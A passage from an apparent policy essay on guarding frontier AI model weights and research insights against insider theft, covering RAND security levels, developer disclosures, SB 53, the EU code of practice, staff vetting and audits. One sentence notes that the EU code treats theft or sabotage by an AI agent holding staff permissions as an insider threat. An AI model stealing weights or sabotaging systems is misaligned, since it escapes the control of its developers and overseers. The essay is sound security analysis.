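The main defence is to divide secrets into compartments, so that few people know a complete method. At level 2, this means informally telling only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds lists of authorised people, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. It also bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research, and uses software to monitor staff for unusual behaviour.

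At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. A planted employee could therefore steal only the secrets of their own compartment. The developer also spreads false details that can identify a leaker, and requires staff to take holidays and rotate duties.

At level 5, staff may have to live on site, and nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This separation is especially hard for AI research because people make progress by combining ideas from different areas. But a developer doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

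### The judgement behind the levels

Both frameworks rest on expert judgement. Neither measures how much theft falls when a developer moves up a level.

RAND's evidence is better for the attacks than for the defences. It looked for a real case of each attack. Where it found none, it listed the attack only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely or several knew of secret cases. It had no comparable test for whether a defence works. Only two of its 32 interviewees specialised in insider threats, while 14 worked at frontier AI companies. Those 14 know which controls are practical, but their employers benefit if experts regard a cheaper set as adequate.

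The scores can look more precise than they are. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave no numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion. For the later report, 20 experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could reduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned the answers into five-point scores, then compared the perceived strength of the attackers and the defences to find levels that seemed too weak or too strong. This is a sensible way to organise opinions, but the experts could all be wrong about the same control.

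Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost.

RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones matter most. The framework is therefore more useful for finding missing measures than for deciding which to adopt first. For example, level 3 includes decoy copies of the weights, although many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective.

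### What developers disclose

Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outbound data resemble parts of RAND's level 3. Anthropic introduced these measures in 2025 to meet its ASL-3 security standard, which did not cover sophisticated insiders. It could therefore meet the standard without showing that it could stop a skilled engineer who worked with the weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misbehaving models. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, quote this as a sign that leading developers recognise the danger from insiders. But the quoted passage describes an aim, and outsiders can't tell from it how many people could copy a model.

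More is known about how OpenAI trains its staff. Mint reports that the company warns employees that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company also tells staff to avoid wearing its logo outside the office, use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies.

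This training mainly protects insights, since a terabyte of weights is too large to copy from a whiteboard. It may help honest people recognise an approach, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has decided to steal. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company also has a security team with experience of insider risk. That account came out in the same month as the charges over a hidden recorder in one of OpenAI's conference rooms.

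xAI's disclosures come from its lawsuit against a former engineer. They are useful evidence about its monitoring, but they concern one alleged theft of files and don't reveal who could reach its weights.

Published rules can also leave out who is responsible for them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used developers' public documents to model a typical frontier company. They found a fair amount about access controls and monitoring but much less about who sets the rules these systems enforce. The documents named nobody in charge of access policy or incident reporting. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such people without disclosing it.

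Access controls protect model weights only from people who aren't on the approved list. The NSA promised to reduce its number of privileged users, but the number rose. Unless a developer discloses how many people are on its list and who is responsible for it, outsiders can't tell if the same thing is happening there.

### Legal duties

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders who might alter or take them. It must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models. Developers must report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

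Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for these plans. A developer could break the law by promising two-person approval and then dropping it, but would not break it by never making the promise. This could discourage companies from making precise commitments. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people could soon die or be badly hurt. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a rival that used it quietly, this rule might never require the developer to report the theft.

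The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including by training staff to recognise and report them and by checking the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

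AI agents can hold the same permissions as staff, including the power to change a company's software and infrastructure, so the EU code also counts theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat.

### Clearance-style vetting

Some researchers propose vetting AI staff much as governments vet people who handle secrets. At RAND's level 4, a general insider-threat programme covers everyone with access to internal systems, while people with direct access to the weights face stricter checks and some monitoring, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve government clearance, or an equivalent check, for access to certain insights at level 5.

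*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, also recommends vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. The participants did not include vetting in their list of the ten most important priorities, perhaps only because they thought other problems were more urgent.

The case for government involvement is strongest when the threat is a planted employee. A company can check an applicant's previous jobs and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign agency. RAND's experts thought a leading state that made the operation a top priority would have more than an 80% chance of succeeding with a planted candidate, so ordinary hiring checks are probably not enough against such a state.

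One objection to vetting is that it delays researchers' work. If vetting took six months (an invented figure), a secret could lose much of its value before a new researcher was allowed to see it, because open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer can limit the disruption by vetting only people who need sensitive access and giving new staff other work while they wait. This is practical for weights, since RAND would let only 20 people copy them, but much less practical for insights, which many researchers need from their first week.

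Vetting could also cause developers to lose some of their best people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and Mint reports that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens. A researcher who can't get one may join a foreign rival and take what she knows with her. An equivalent check without a citizenship rule would prevent some of these losses, and someone who failed it could still do work that doesn't involve the most valuable secrets.

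The third objection is that vetting may turn into suspicion by nationality. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. Supporters of stricter rules can reasonably argue that a foreign state finds it easier to pressure its own citizens, especially if their relatives still live there, but this doesn't justify excluding everyone from one country.

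Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, 500 of them from one country, and that five in 1,000 of this group steal, compared with one in 1,000 of the other staff. The developer should expect 2.5 thieves in the group and 1.5 among everyone else. Excluding the whole group would remove more than half of the expected thieves, but more than 99% of the people excluded would be honest. A foreign agency could also respond by recruiting someone of another nationality.

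Suspicion of foreign-born staff can also make coercion harder to detect. An engineer whose family is threatened has good reason not to report it if she expects to lose her job because of where she was born. A fairer policy would apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, and consider each person's ties and the pressure on them individually. RAND's level 5 includes guards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, which gives them some help against threats.

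Even careful vetting can fail. Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte, Jack Teixeira and Robert Hanssen all held security clearances. These cases don't show how often vetting fails, because they leave out the people vetting kept out, but they do show that a developer shouldn't relax its other controls for staff who have passed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call clearance a more direct defence against planted employees than dividing secrets, though an imperfect one.

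Repeating the checks may help with people who become threats after they join. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the newspaper that the traditional approach of verifying someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it fits the evidence that most known insiders became threats after joining. RAND's level 3 includes new screening every six months, which partly addresses this problem.

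### Who checks the controls

RAND's framework includes increasingly demanding tests. At level 1, the developer's own team looks for weaknesses at least once a year. At level 2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the developer considers the system secure. Level 3 adds a simulated insider attack, in which an elite outside team receives staff logins, the system's design and its code. The team can ask for more access if it needs it to test other parts of the system.

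These tests could reveal a great deal, but a developer can run them without publishing the results. The evidence above for the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI describe consists of the companies' own statements. The NSA overstated its progress in reports to Congress, which is a reason to be cautious about such statements.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators a fuller account. Its section on insider threats would include the number of people with each kind of access, how the company vets them, how it monitors staff, and its records of security violations. They acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond current industry practice. They would keep the insider section confidential because its details could help someone plan a theft.

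Confidential reporting would let a regulator compare companies and see whether a company's access list was growing. The public would have to trust the regulator, but that is better than trusting only the company. The regulator would also need a way to verify the figures, because it couldn't spot false ones from the reports alone.

Outside auditors could check developers' controls, but they need agreed methods. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level simulated attacks second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, and two of those three own shares in it. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than the testing firms to write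 the standards, though it doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

An auditor also needs more tests than a developer may expect. Suppose that an outside team makes 20 independent attempts to steal a dummy file with an insider's access, and the controls stop them all. The true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, because

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 5%

so a run of 20 failures would happen about one time in 20 even at that rate. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. Few companies would pay for 300 elaborate attacks, but auditors could repeat simpler tests that often, such as sending approvers requests with invalid reasons.

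The results would apply only to the kinds of attack the team tried and the controls in place at the time. Carlucci and colleagues warn that safeguards can weaken gradually through everyday practice, without any single failure. A developer might pass an audit in January and then approve 30 more people for access by June, each for a good reason. To catch that, the auditor would also have to check the access list between tests.
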